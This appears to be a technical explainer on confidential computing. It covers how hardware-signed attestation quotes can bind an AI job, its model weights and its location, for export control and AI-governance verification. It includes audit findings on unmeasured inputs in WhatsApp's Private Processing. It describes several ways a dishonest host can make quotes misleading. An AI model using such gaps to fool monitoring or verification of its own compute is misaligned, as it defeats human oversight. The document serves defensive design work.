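# Binding a job, its model weights and its location in one hardware-signed quote

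## What a hardware quote is and what it proves

A hardware quote is a signed digital statement about the software that a processor has loaded into a protected part of its memory. Anyone who has the chip maker's public certificates can check the signature remotely, and so learn something about a rented server without trusting the company that runs it. The technique belongs to confidential computing, a branch of computer security that has spread mainly through cloud services. Some security engineers and people who work on AI governance want a single quote to cover which job a machine ran, which model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) it used, and where the machine was.

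A customer who doesn't trust an operator needs evidence from the chip itself. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the head of an industry consortium, describes a customer who asks an untrusted operator to run a workload in a protected area. The operator says it has done so, but a dishonest operator would give the same answer as an honest one.

### What the processor isolates, and from whom

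On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of every tenant. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that prevents this by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Often, the processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and keeps the key in registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only ciphertext. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it can still see the pattern of memory accesses.

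The operator's software beneath the TEE (firmware, operating system, hypervisor) is called the host, and the design assumes it is hostile. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of slides on AMD's current TEE, lists what a hostile cloud provider might do: run a malicious hypervisor, place malicious tenants beside the customer, install devices that read memory directly, misconfigure the platform, or alter the customer's software before launching it. AMD trusts the provider only for availability, because no quote can stop a provider from declining to run the machine.

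A customer must still trust the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how developers build TEE software, lists these parts as the processor, the TEE firmware and the protected code. The first two come from the hardware vendor, so a customer who stops trusting the cloud provider ends up trusting Intel or AMD instead, as *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential computing in public clouds, notes.

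TEEs can protect a single process or a whole virtual machine. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the older design, protect a single process, called an enclave. Early enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-built software, which ruled out most existing programs. A confidential virtual machine instead protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and unmodified applications. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates this shift to AMD SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel TDX in 2021. The larger boundary is nearly necessary for AI work, since running a large model takes GPU drivers and much other software that would be laborious to rewrite for an enclave. But it also enlarges the trusted computing base, which now includes the guest's kernel and any flaws in it. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) aims to restore the smaller base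 by running SGX-style enclaves within a confidential virtual machine. Intel TDX also still relies on SGX, because the program that signs TDX quotes is itself an SGX enclave.

### One quote from start to finish

The process begins at launch. As the host loads the virtual machine, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of its contents, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the input changes. This recorded hash is the measurement. Powell gives AMD's rule in slightly simplified form:

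LD ← Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

LD is the running launch digest, and ‖ means the hardware joins the values end to end before hashing them. Each new digest is computed from the previous one, so the final value depends on every page and on the order of loading. A host that loads one altered page gets a different digest and has no practical way to restore the expected one. SGX and SEV-SNP report one measurement of this kind. TDX has five registers, according to *They don't care about this*, and software can update four of them while the machine runs.

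Next, software inside the virtual machine asks the hardware for a report and supplies 64 bytes it chooses, called the report data. Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* states that quote generation always happens inside the guest, so the host cannot request a quote on the guest's behalf. AMD's request travels through the hypervisor, but the guest encrypts it with a key it received at launch, so the hypervisor can deliver or drop the request but not rewrite it.

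The report then needs a signature that outsiders can check. On Intel machines, a small program called the quoting enclave checks that the report came from its own host, then signs it with an attestation key, a private key reserved for this purpose. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* defines the quote as this signed report. AMD's security processor signs the report directly, and AMD calls the result an attestation report. AMD derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and the firmware version numbers, so the key changes whenever the reported firmware version changes.

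A signature from an unknown key proves nothing, so a chain of certificates has to connect the key to an authority the verifier already trusts. On Intel machines, the quoting enclave generates the attestation key, and a second enclave certifies the public half with the platform's key. Intel's certificate authority certifies the platform's key after the operator registers the machine, and Intel requires a new registration whenever someone adds or replaces a processor. AMD's chain runs from its root authority through an intermediate authority to the chip's key.

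The last step is verification, which any party can do anywhere. Intel names four checks that a verifier may run:

- The signature is good and its certificates lead to Intel, so the quote came from a genuine Intel processor.
- The firmware and other trusted components are at an acceptable version.
- The measurements match the values that the verifier expects.
- The report data holds what it should, such as a particular public key or the verifier's own nonce.

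A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends before the quote is made. A signed quote that contains it can't be a replay of an old quote. The verifier also has to keep its reference files current. Intel sets the lists of revoked certificates and current firmware versions to expire 30 days after download.

A quote that passes all four checks proves that a genuine processor, with a known firmware version, loaded software with a particular hash, and that this software supplied these 64 bytes. It does not prove that the software is well written, and the hash means little to a verifier who cannot tell which source code produced it.

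### Who does what: the roles in RFC 9334

Chip makers use different names for the same parts. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, supplied a common vocabulary in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document that sets no standard. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the machine that produces evidence about itself the attester. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing a decryption key or granting a licence. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One organisation may hold several of these roles. For example, a model owner who checks quotes before sending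 out its weights is both verifier and relying party.

RFC 9334 also divides the attester into an attesting environment, which collects and signs claims, and a target environment, which the claims describe. Isolation between them keeps the target from forging evidence about itself. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware is the attesting environment for the launch image, and the guest cannot change the claims about that image. But the guest does supply the 64 bytes of report data. Powell notes that AMD's firmware copies these bytes into the report without interpreting them, so a program that writes the wrong city there will still get a valid signature.

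A verifier therefore checks claims about the job, weights and location in two steps. The hardware's signature identifies the software, and the verifier then uses knowledge of that software's code to decide whether to believe what it wrote. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation, where each layer measures the next before starting it.

Two cautions about hardware quotes matter for location. First, an endorsement covers every device of the same hardware model, so a genuine processor in the wrong country passes the same signature check as one in the right country. Second, a nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may be much older, so a quote signed this minute can contain a position measured last week.

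### What a TPM adds

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate security chip, or a virtual copy of one, that stores and signs measurements of how a machine booted. These measurements come from measured boot, in which each component hashes the next before passing control to it, so the firmware hashes the bootloader and the bootloader hashes the kernel. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) contrasts this with secure boot, which halts the machine when a signature check fails. Measured boot only records the measurements, and whoever reads them later has to judge them.

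A TPM does not isolate a workload or take measurements by itself. As Birkholz and colleagues observe, another component has to supply the values, so the trustworthiness of a TPM's quote also depends on that component.

Here, a TPM extends the record past launch. The launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine covers the initial image, but kernels, drivers and applications may load afterwards. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes virtual TPMs as a way to keep evidence of those later stages. To link the two records, the guest puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the quote's report data, so the hardware's signature covers the key that signs the later measurements. A physical TPM on the mainboard can record the host's own boot, which the guest's quote does not cover.

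### Two promises that can fail separately

A TEE offers confidentiality, meaning that nobody outside can read the data, and integrity, meaning that nobody outside can alter the code or the data. For a quote, integrity also requires that the statement the hardware signed be true. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic write that the model owner wants confidentiality for the weights, the customer wants it for the inputs and outputs, and neither wants to have to trust the other or the service provider.

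Confidentiality depends on integrity. An operator who can substitute the code can make it send the secrets out over the network without breaking any encryption, which is why Gloria Z concludes that privacy is impossible without integrity. Integrity also depends on confidentiality, but only that of the attestation key. If an attacker reads model weights out of protected memory, the owner suffers a serious loss, but the quote remains true because the machine did run that job with those weights. An attacker who reads the attestation key, however, can sign any statement in that machine's name, including one about software that never ran. Confidentiality is soon lost too, since a model owner who receives a convincing forged quote will send the weights to an unprotected machine.

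Designs built on attestation tend to assume that this second case won't happen. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking quotes from many kinds of hardware, explicitly assumes that nobody can make the TEE sign false measurements. Researchers have broken that assumption on real hardware, mostly with physical access to the machine. An authority that only wants to know what ran and where can tolerate many data leaks, but not one that exposes a signing key.

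### Why the three claims belong in one quote

Several parties have a use for a single quote that covers a job, its model weights and its location. A cloud customer wants the model it pays for to process its data in a country that its contract allows. A model owner wants its weights to run only under approved code in an approved building. An export-control authority, which licenses advanced chips for only some destinations, wants to know that a chip is still at its licensed location and is doing the work the licence permits. Parties to a possible international agreement on AI would want to check one another's declarations of what their data centres run.

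Separate certificates for the job, the weights and the location don't prove that all three belong to the same machine. For example, an operator might have three machines. Machine A is idle in the licensed data centre. Machine B, elsewhere, runs the approved job on a small stand-in model. Machine C, in an undeclared hall, uses the powerful model for something else. The operator gets a location certificate from A, a job certificate from B and a weights certificate from C. All three are true and validly signed, but a reader who saw them together would wrongly conclude that the approved job ran on the powerful model in the licensed data centre.

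The certificates show that each property belongs to at least one machine (∃a Place(a), ∃b Job(b) and ∃c Weights(c)). The relying party needs to know that a single machine has all three (∃m [Job(m) ∧ Weights(m) ∧ Place(m)]), which does not follow from the certificates.

Putting the same nonce into all three certificates shows that they are recent, but not that they come from one machine, because three machines can each include the same nonce. Requiring the same platform identifier, a value unique to one processor, ties the certificates to one processor, but a host can run several confidential virtual machines on it. Gloria Z warns that an operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model beside the one that the auditor inspects. The approved job could then run in one while the powerful weights sit in the other, under the same identifier. The three claims therefore have to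 come from the same running virtual machine and describe the same run.

Birkholz and colleagues state the general requirement that evidence be tied to its target so securely that nobody can trick the verifier into accepting claims from a different, perhaps more trustworthy, environment. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) addresses the same problem for a client who holds a valid quote but cannot tell whether it describes the server at the other end of the connection. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) addresses it for systems that send an attestation alongside a cryptographic proof, which leaves each "independently substitutable". To bind each to the other, the enclave hashes the proof's commitment together with the request details and puts the result in the report data, and the proof incorporates a hash of the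 attestation.

The same technique is simpler for the job, weights and location. Software inside the virtual machine writes all three into one structured text, the claims document, and puts a hash of that text in the report data with the verifier's nonce. One signature then covers everything. If an operator replaces any claim with a true statement about another machine, the hash changes.

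## Which field of the quote should carry each claim

One signature covers every field of a quote, so a designer can put the job, weights and location in one field or spread them over several. The host fills some fields before the virtual machine starts, the guest fills others while it runs, and the hardware computes the rest.

### The fields and who writes them

The TDX rows below follow Intel's base specification (2025) and the field sizes in Intel's metadata tables. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of TDX's report data. The AMD rows follow AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). "Hardware" includes the vendor's signed firmware.

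| Field | Bytes | Who sets it | When | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX: MRTD | 48 | Hardware, from the pages the host loads | During launch | No |
| TDX: RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 each | Guest | While it runs | Yes, but only by extension |
| TDX: MRCONFIGID | 48 | Host | Before it loads any pages | No |
| TDX: MROWNER | 48 | Host | Before it loads any pages | No |
| TDX: MROWNERCONFIG | 48 | Host | Before it loads any pages | No |
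| TDX: report data | 64 | Guest | At each request | Yes, with every new quote |
| SEV-SNP: launch measurement | 48 | Hardware, from the pages the host loads | During launch | No |
| SEV-SNP: host data | 32 | Host | During launch | No |
| SEV-SNP: report data | 64 | Guest | At each request | Yes, with every new report |
| SEV-SNP: chip identifier | 64 | Hardware | Fixed for each chip | No, but a platform setting can replace it with zeros |

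MRTD is the launch measurement of a trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine. The host uses one command to add each page and record its address in the digest, and a second to measure the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. Intel lets the loader skip the second command for pages that the guest will wipe. If a dishonest host skipped it for other pages, the digest would no longer match the reference value.

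For an ordinary cloud machine, Rezabek and colleagues map MRTD to the virtual firmware alone. The firmware's settings go into RTMR0, the kernel and its boot parameters into RTMR1, and applications into RTMR2, while RTMR3 is reserved. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial on checking TDX quotes, likewise compares MRTD with a signed reference value for Google's firmware. A verifier who checked only MRTD would accept any kernel and any program that this firmware can boot.

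Intel suggests a use for each of the three host-set fields: MRCONFIGID for the configuration of the operating system or runtime, MROWNER for the owner's identity, and MROWNERCONFIG for settings specific to the workload. The hardware doesn't enforce these uses, and some services don't use the fields at all. Phala's confidential cloud deployments usually leave all three at zero, according to its documentation, *Attestation fields*.

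AMD's specification also lets the host request a report about a guest without the guest's involvement. The report shows the guest's genuine launch measurement, but the firmware fills the report data with zeros and marks the request as the host's. The report therefore can't pass for a claim by the guest if the verifier checks the report data.

A verifier first has to read an 8-byte settings field that carries no claims, called ATTRIBUTES on TDX and the guest policy on SEV-SNP. It records whether the host may debug the virtual machine. If debugging is allowed, the host can alter the guest's memory, so anything the guest writes could come from the host.

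### Extending a runtime register

Guest software can't write a value of its choice into a runtime register. It hands over a digest, and the hardware hashes the register's old contents together with it:

new = SHA-384(old ‖ digest)

Each register starts as 48 zero bytes. Suppose that a program loads a job file with digest J and then a weights file with digest W, and extends the register each time:

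R₁ = SHA-384(0 ‖ J)

R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ ‖ W)

If the weights came first and the job second, the final value would be SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ W) ‖ J), which is different because the last hash has a different input. As a small example, suppose the register holds two digits, J = 12, W = 34, and the remainder after division by 97 replaces SHA-384. Putting the job first gives 0012 mod 97 = 12, then 1234 mod 97 = 70. Putting the weights first gives 0034 mod 97 = 34, then 3412 mod 97 = 17.

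With the real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a digest that returns the register to an earlier value. An attacker who takes over the guest after launch can therefore add entries but can't remove existing ones, which is the main advantage of these registers.

However, a verifier cannot interpret the final value alone. The guest also has to send an event log, which lists the items in order, so that the verifier can repeat the hashing and check the result against the signed value. The log needs no separate signature, since a false log would produce the wrong value. Phala uses RTMR3 in this way. Its software hashes each application component separately, including the container configuration and an instance identifier, and extends the register with each digest in turn. A virtual machine that runs a hundred jobs will have at least a hundred entries, and only a restart clears them.

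### What SEV-SNP and Arm CCA offer

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. AMD's firmware finalises the launch measurement before the guest executes its first instruction, and nothing changes it afterwards. One workaround is to put everything that needs to be measured into the launch image. This works for a small, fixed program but not well for one that downloads its task.

The other way is a virtual TPM. Intel modelled its runtime registers on a TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs), so the extension rule has the same form. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which documents the AI company's encrypted inference service, shows both arrangements in commercial use. On Intel machines the evidence includes MRTD and the four RTMRs, and on AMD machines it includes the launch measurement and the PCRs of a virtual TPM.

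The AMD arrangement adds a component that the verifier must trust, the virtual TPM. A virtual TPM run by the host would not protect against a dishonest host, which could reset its registers at will. Rezabek and colleagues point to designs such as COCONUT-SVSM, which runs the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine. An AMD guest has four privilege levels, with level 0 the most privileged, and the firmware lets software request a report only for its own level or a less privileged one. If the virtual TPM runs at level 0 and the guest's ordinary operating system runs at a less privileged level, the operating system can't obtain a report that appears to come from the TPM.

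Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) follows Intel's pattern. It has one launch measurement, the Realm Initial Measurement, and four Realm Extensible Measurements, which the guest extends as it would an RTMR. The Linux kernel already exposes Intel's and Arm's registers through one interface. In 2025 Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commodity hardware with CCA, so for now CCA matters more to people designing a claims format than to people deploying one.

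### Signed and true

For all of these fields, the hardware's signature shows only that somebody placed a value in the field, not that the value is true. The launch measurements are the partial exception, because the hardware itself computes them from the loaded pages.

A location claim in a field that the host sets is only as trustworthy as the host. For example, a host can write the SHA-256 hash of the word "Frankfurt" into AMD's host data. The signature shows that the host supplied this value at launch and that nobody has changed it since, but a host in any other city can write the same 32 bytes and get an equally valid signature.

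Suppose the same host instead writes the hash of a job specification in the field. The guest can read the field, hash the specification it received, and refuse to start if the two differ. Intel gives the guest read access to all three host-set fields, and an AMD guest finds the host data in its own report. If the verifier knows from the measurements that the guest's code makes this comparison, a false value no longer helps the host, because the job won't run. A host-set field can therefore carry a claim that the guest can check for itself, such as the hash of a file, but not the city, which the guest can't check.

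Report data has a different weakness, because the guest sets it and the signature does not show how the guest obtained the value. One program could write a weights digest there after hashing every byte of the file it is about to load, while another could copy a digest from a settings file that the host supplied. Both would get valid signatures over digests that look alike, and a verifier could tell the programs apart only by the measurements elsewhere in the quote. For location, even good code is not enough, because it may accurately report a false position from a spoofed receiver.

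Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this kind of binding on a software-emulated TPM. One register held a digest representing the model, and the quote included a hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome combined with a fresh nonce. The checking program detected a changed model digest, a replayed quote and a forged outcome. But the model digest was only a label extended into the register, as Sokolov acknowledges. Sokolov did not hash an actual model, so the register would have shown the approved value whatever model was running. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a signature protects a value once it is in the field, but it does not show how to get a true value into the field.

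### Fitting a claims document into 64 bytes

A claims document that names a job, a set of weights and a position, with the position's time and error margin, easily runs to several hundred bytes. The report data field holds only 64, and it has other uses. Google's tutorial fills the whole field with a random nonce. Cohere uses it to bind an encryption key, so customers can be sure their requests are readable only inside the attested machine.

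Putting only the document's hash in report data solves the space problem. The guest sends the document alongside the quote, and the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the signed hash. This is a hash commitment, meaning that once the hardware has signed the hash, nobody can feasibly produce a different document that has the same hash. A SHA-384 hash takes 48 of the field's 64 bytes and leaves 16 for a short nonce, while a SHA-512 hash takes all 64. With either one, the nonce and any public keys can also go inside the document, where the same hash covers them.

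The verifier still needs the text that was hashed. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues found that Trustee, an open-source verifier, reported only the digest of the policy that governs which containers a virtual machine may run, so a relying party could not tell what the policy allowed. They added a component that reads the policy and lists the permitted container images, commands and debug settings.

There is a more mundane difficulty. A hash function works on bytes, and many different sequences of bytes can have the same meaning. These two JSON texts, for example, state the same two facts:

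```
{"weights":"9f2c","place":"DE"}
{"place": "DE", "weights": "9f2c"}
```

A program that reads either text gets the same weights and the same location. But the first text is 31 bytes long and the second is 34, and their SHA-384 hashes look unrelated. If the guest hashes the first, and the verifier's software rebuilds the second from its own records and hashes that, an honest machine fails the check.

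The verifier can avoid this by hashing the exact bytes that arrive, before interpreting them. That works only if every program that handles the text passes it on unaltered, which is hard to guarantee with logs and databases over several years. It also doesn't help a verifier who wants to compute the expected hash in advance. A more reliable solution is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives every document exactly one permitted sequence of bytes. The rules fix the order of the names, remove optional spaces and allow one way of writing each number and each character. Google uses text encoded this way for the value it writes into MROWNER, and its tool rebuilds the text and hashes it with SHA-384.

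The rules should also forbid repeated names. If a text has two entries called "place", some programs keep the first and others keep the last. Two verifiers could then compute the same hash but read different countries from the text.

The specification of the claims document also has to define how digests inside the document are encoded before hashing. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for passing on TDX claims, writes MRTD as 96 hexadecimal characters that stand for 48 bytes. Hashing the characters gives a different result from hashing the bytes, and changing the letters from lower to upper case gives a third.

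### A field for each claim

The simplest design puts all three claims only in the claims document. It works on both vendors' machines and needs no event log. However, any guest software with access to the quote interface can use report data to commit to a new document for as long as the virtual machine runs, so the verifier has to trust all of that software until shutdown. Moving a claim to a field that is fixed earlier reduces the amount of software the verifier has to trust, but the field can't be fixed before the claim's value is known.

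The operator knows the job before launch, so it can be built into the launch image. This gives the strongest evidence, because the hardware measures the job and the guest doesn't have to compare anything. But each new job then needs a new image and a new reference value. AMD eases this a little with an identity block, in which the owner signs the expected launch measurement. The firmware checks the block at launch, and the report includes a digest of the owner's key. A verifier can then accept any launch measurement signed with that key, but must trust whoever holds it.

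A host-set field is the better choice for most jobs because one approved image can then run many of them, with a small launcher that makes the comparison described above. The natural field is MROWNERCONFIG on TDX and host data on SEV-SNP, where the hash has to be SHA-256 because SHA-384 doesn't fit in 32 bytes. Public cloud customers can set these fields only if the provider offers a way. Otherwise, they have to use a runtime register or its virtual equivalent.

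Weights are usually too large for the launch image, so the guest loads them after it starts, and their digest belongs in a runtime register. This is RTMR3 on TDX or a virtual TPM's register on SEV-SNP. The launcher should extend the register before it starts the program that answers users' requests. That program handles input from strangers and is the part of the guest an attacker is most likely to compromise, so the digest should be recorded before it runs. If someone later swaps the weights through the launcher, the log will contain both digests in order. A host-set field could also hold the weights digest, which suits a machine that only ever serves one model. On SEV-SNP, the hash of the virtual TPM's public key also needs a place in report data, and it can go inside the claims document.

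A location claim needs a recent measurement, so it should go in report data through the claims document. A runtime register would permanently keep every old position, which might help an auditor who wants the machine's history but would make each check longer than the last. A host-set field records only what the host asserted at launch.

AMD's chip identifier identifies the processor that the location claim is about, but doesn't give its location. One setting replaces the identifier with zeros. AMD also lets a cloud provider have reports signed with a key issued to the provider instead of one derived from the chip, and the host can restrict guests to that key. With both settings on, the verifier can tell that the report came from a genuine AMD processor in that provider's fleet, but not which one. A verifier who cares about location should require a non-zero identifier and a signature from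 the chip's own key.

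## Fixing the job specification

A hash of a job specification fixes only what the specification contains. If the specification says only "summarise contracts", the operator can change everything else about the run without changing the hash. The specification therefore has to list every setting that could turn the approved job into a different one.

### What the specification has to list

| Item | What an operator could change if the item were missing |
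|---|---|
| Software image, by digest | The program itself |
| Command line | The program's mode, for example from answering questions to training |
| Environment variables | Which libraries the program loads and where it looks for files |
| Feature flags | Whether a safety filter or an audit log is on |
| Input data, by digest | The dataset or the system prompt |
| Limits on steps or tokens | The scale, from a short test to a full training run |
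| Permitted network connections | Where data goes, and whether another machine does the real work |
| Handling of outputs | Who can read the results, and whether copies go into logs |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. It belongs in the specification because a different prompt can make the same program and weights perform a different task.

Here is a specification for a job that summarises 5,000 contracts, with shortened digests:

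```
{
  "image": "sha256:4be1...",
  "command": ["/bin/summarise", "--batch", "16"],
  "environment": {"THREADS": "32"},
  "flags": {"tool_use": false, "debug_log": false},
  "inputs": {
    "contracts.jsonl": "sha256:90c7...",
    "system_prompt.txt": "sha256:1d5f..."
  },
  "limits": {"output_tokens": 2000000, "hours": 12},
  "network": [],
  "outputs": {"summaries.jsonl": "encrypt to key sha256:e35a..."}
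}
```

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. Two million of them allow 400 per summary, which leaves little room for other work. But the virtual machine keeps its token count in memory, so the host can reset the count by restarting the machine. To prevent this, the boot software can generate a random number at each start and wait for the verifier to sign a permit containing it. The verifier issues only one permit per job.

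This job needs no network access. If a job does need it, the specification should list the other end's public key as well as its address for each permitted connection, because the host controls the network and can redirect traffic meant for any address.

The software that reads the specification should reject any file with a missing or unknown entry. Otherwise, if a specification doesn't mention tool use and the program allows it by default, the hash covers a permission that nobody reading the specification can see.

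### How the specification becomes binding

One launch image can serve many jobs if it contains a launcher, which is a small, measured boot program. The launcher checks each job's specification against a hash covered by the quote, then starts only what the specification allows.

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, uses a boot program of this kind. The specification is a file called tinfoil-config.yml, which, according to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, declares the containers (programs packaged with the files they need), resources, models and request routing. The machine starts in this order:

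1. The processor measures the virtual firmware, which is the first code to run.
2. It also measures the kernel and the initrd, a small temporary file system that holds the first programs the kernel starts. The kernel's command line, a short text of boot settings, contains the hash of tinfoil-config.yml.
3. The boot program, which is in the initrd, hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the hash in the command line.
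4. It mounts the model weights as read-only volumes and checks them against their own published hashes.
5. It fetches attestations from attached devices such as GPUs and, as Gloria Z describes, adds the outcomes to the report that the hardware signs.

If the host edits the configuration file, the comparison in step 3 fails. If it also edits the hash in the command line, the measurement changes and the verifier detects it. On TDX, the verifier has to know which register holds that measurement. Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images*, which documents another system of this type, lists the command line under RTMR2, while Rezabek and colleagues put the boot parameters in RTMR1.

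Tinfoil gives each configuration its own measurement and publishes it. This suits a service that runs unchanged for weeks, but an operator with hundreds of different jobs would do better to put the hash in a host-set field.

A boot program can also accept any specification and record its hash in a runtime register before starting the job. An auditor will then learn which job ran, but only afterwards. A model owner who wants to prevent the wrong job from running needs the comparison. The boot program can do both, and recording the hash adds almost no overhead.

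The boot program can enforce only some lines of the job specification. It can refuse an image with the wrong digest, set the environment variables and close the network. But only the application can count tokens or encrypt its results, so the lines that require this are binding only if somebody has read the application's code and found that it does so.

### What escaped measurement in WhatsApp's service

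WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, which also stops Meta's servers from summarising them with AI. Meta's solution, Private Processing, sends messages to models running inside SEV-SNP virtual machines. Before launching it, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways outsiders or Meta's own staff could defeat it. Six consultants carried out the review in February 2025 with full access to the source code and the deployed machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity.

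Two of the eight were inputs that the launch measurement did not cover. The host gave each virtual machine a disk image of configuration files, and one of these files set environment variables for a service that started with the machine. Linux has a variable that makes a program load an extra library as it starts. An engineer with access to the host could have supplied the variable and a malicious library, replaced the main service, and sent users' messages out through the logs. No measurement covered the disk image, so the quote would have remained valid.

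The other input was the ACPI tables, which a host uses to describe the machine's hardware to the guest's operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs during boot. A malicious hypervisor could add a table for a device that doesn't exist and use it to read or write the guest's memory. Hess and colleagues confirmed this by having such a table write a marker value into memory. In either case, a quote naming the approved job would have been false, even though every signature was genuine.

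Meta fixed both problems before launch. The guest now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, all from a short list of safe characters. A new bootloader checks the ACPI tables against an expected digest, which the launch measurement covers.

Gloria Z draws a general rule from the audit: the measurement must cover every component that influences the model's behaviour. To put it more exactly, let m stand for everything the quote covers, u for everything else the host can feed to the guest, and P for the property that the verifier cares about, such as "results leave only in encrypted form". The quote supports P only if

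P(m, u) is true for every u that the guest accepts.

Before the audit, one line in a configuration file was an input u that made P false. A developer can fix this by moving the input into m, as Meta did with the ACPI tables, or by having measured code reject dangerous values, as Meta did with the environment variables. Measuring the input is safer, because validation works only if the developer thought of every dangerous value.

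However, some inputs can't be measured in advance, such as users' requests, lists of revoked software or the time of day. Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a guest that takes the time from an authenticated network source at boot, then counts forward with a processor timer that the hypervisor can't influence. The guest also receives files from the host through two channels. One closes before the first user request, and the other stays open for files that need refreshing. Measured code checks each file before the guest uses it.

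The test also applies to files that look like plain data. Meta's models were stored in Python's pickle format, which can carry instructions that run when a program opens the file. Meta has since moved to software that doesn't load pickle files.

A digest can even cover every byte of an input without recording what the input is for. Meta's digest for private files, such as prompts and weights, hashed the contents in order of file name but left out the names. Suppose a folder holds one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. An engineer could rename the files so that the service used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, and the digest would stay the same as long as the contents kept their order. Meta left this issue open, replying that private files can't run unmeasured code. That addresses the danger of a takeover, but the renaming would still mislead a verifier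 who wants to know which instructions the model followed. The example specification above avoids the problem by listing each file's name next to its digest.

A second firm, NCC Group, audited the service in parallel. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host could have extracted data. An explicit list of permitted connections would have exposed these interfaces. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends negative testing, in which developers feed the guest malicious inputs and observe the results. In the formula, such a test can find a u that makes P false, but it can't show that none exists.

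### The gap between launch and run

Even a complete launch measurement describes only what the hardware loaded. A program in the image may never run, or it may run without having any effect. Meta's virtual machines contained a service that checked private files against a public log, but the main service didn't depend on the result, so it could start even if the check failed. Meta added the dependency, and Hess and colleagues confirmed by testing that a failed check now stops the main service from starting.

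An attacker may also alter a program after launch. A compromised kernel can modify programs, swap shared libraries or edit configuration files without changing the launch measurement. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general limit of confidential virtual machines, whose attestation covers only static measurements from boot. Several partial remedies exist.

The simplest measure is to put less in the image. A machine without a shell, a package manager or remote login gives an attacker fewer ways in and fewer tools once inside. Meta's base image contains little beyond the Linux kernel, the program that requests quotes, a bridge to the host and software for collecting metrics. The only extra kernel modules are the GPU drivers. Those drivers are large, though, and a model that runs on GPUs needs them.

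A read-only file system prevents changes to programs on the disk. Linux supports this with dm-verity, which Edgeless Systems' *Constellation images* describes for the company's confidential virtual machines. The builder hashes every block of the disk, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one root hash remains. With 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, one block holds 128 hashes, so three levels of hashing are enough for a 1 GiB disk, which has 262,144 blocks. The root hash goes into the measured kernel command line. Whenever the guest's kernel reads a block, it checks the block against the root hash, and the check fails if the host has changed even one byte of that block. dm-verity checks only data read from the disk, so it does not detect an attacker changing a program already in memory.

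The guest can also request a second quote when the job ends. Because nobody can remove entries from a runtime register, the second quote will reveal any unapproved program that the guest recorded in the meantime. The guest should generate a key pair at start-up and include the public half in both quotes. Otherwise, the host could get the second quote from a fresh copy of the machine.

Keylime, an open-source system for monitoring servers, takes this further by checking each machine periodically. Its evidence includes file hashes that the Linux kernel records as the machine runs. Keylime's *Attestation Security* cautions that the verifier still has to trust the software that writes these records. The same applies to a second quote. An attacker who takes over the kernel through a flaw in memory may never load a new file, so there may be no entry to find.

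### Receipts for individual outputs

A batch job can put the hash of its results in the final quote. With that method, a service that answers thousands of requests would need a quote for each answer, so it's more practical for the guest to sign a short receipt for each answer with its own key and use one quote to authenticate that key.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for such receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, not a standard. Each receipt covers one inference (a request and its response). It contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the quote, along with the machine's measurements, the time and a few operating figures such as peak memory use.

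On TDX, software inside the virtual machine generates the signing key and puts a hash that covers its public half in the quote's report data. The key may sign nothing except receipts. If report data already holds the hash of a claims document, the public key can go in that document, since Tsyrulnikov permits other ways of binding it. The verifier then makes four main checks:

- The receipt's signature matches the key that the quote vouches for.
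- The quote itself is valid, and its hash matches the one in the receipt.
- The measurements in the receipt equal those in the quote, and the verifier's policy accepts them.
- A nonce or a list of receipts already seen shows that nobody is replaying an old receipt.

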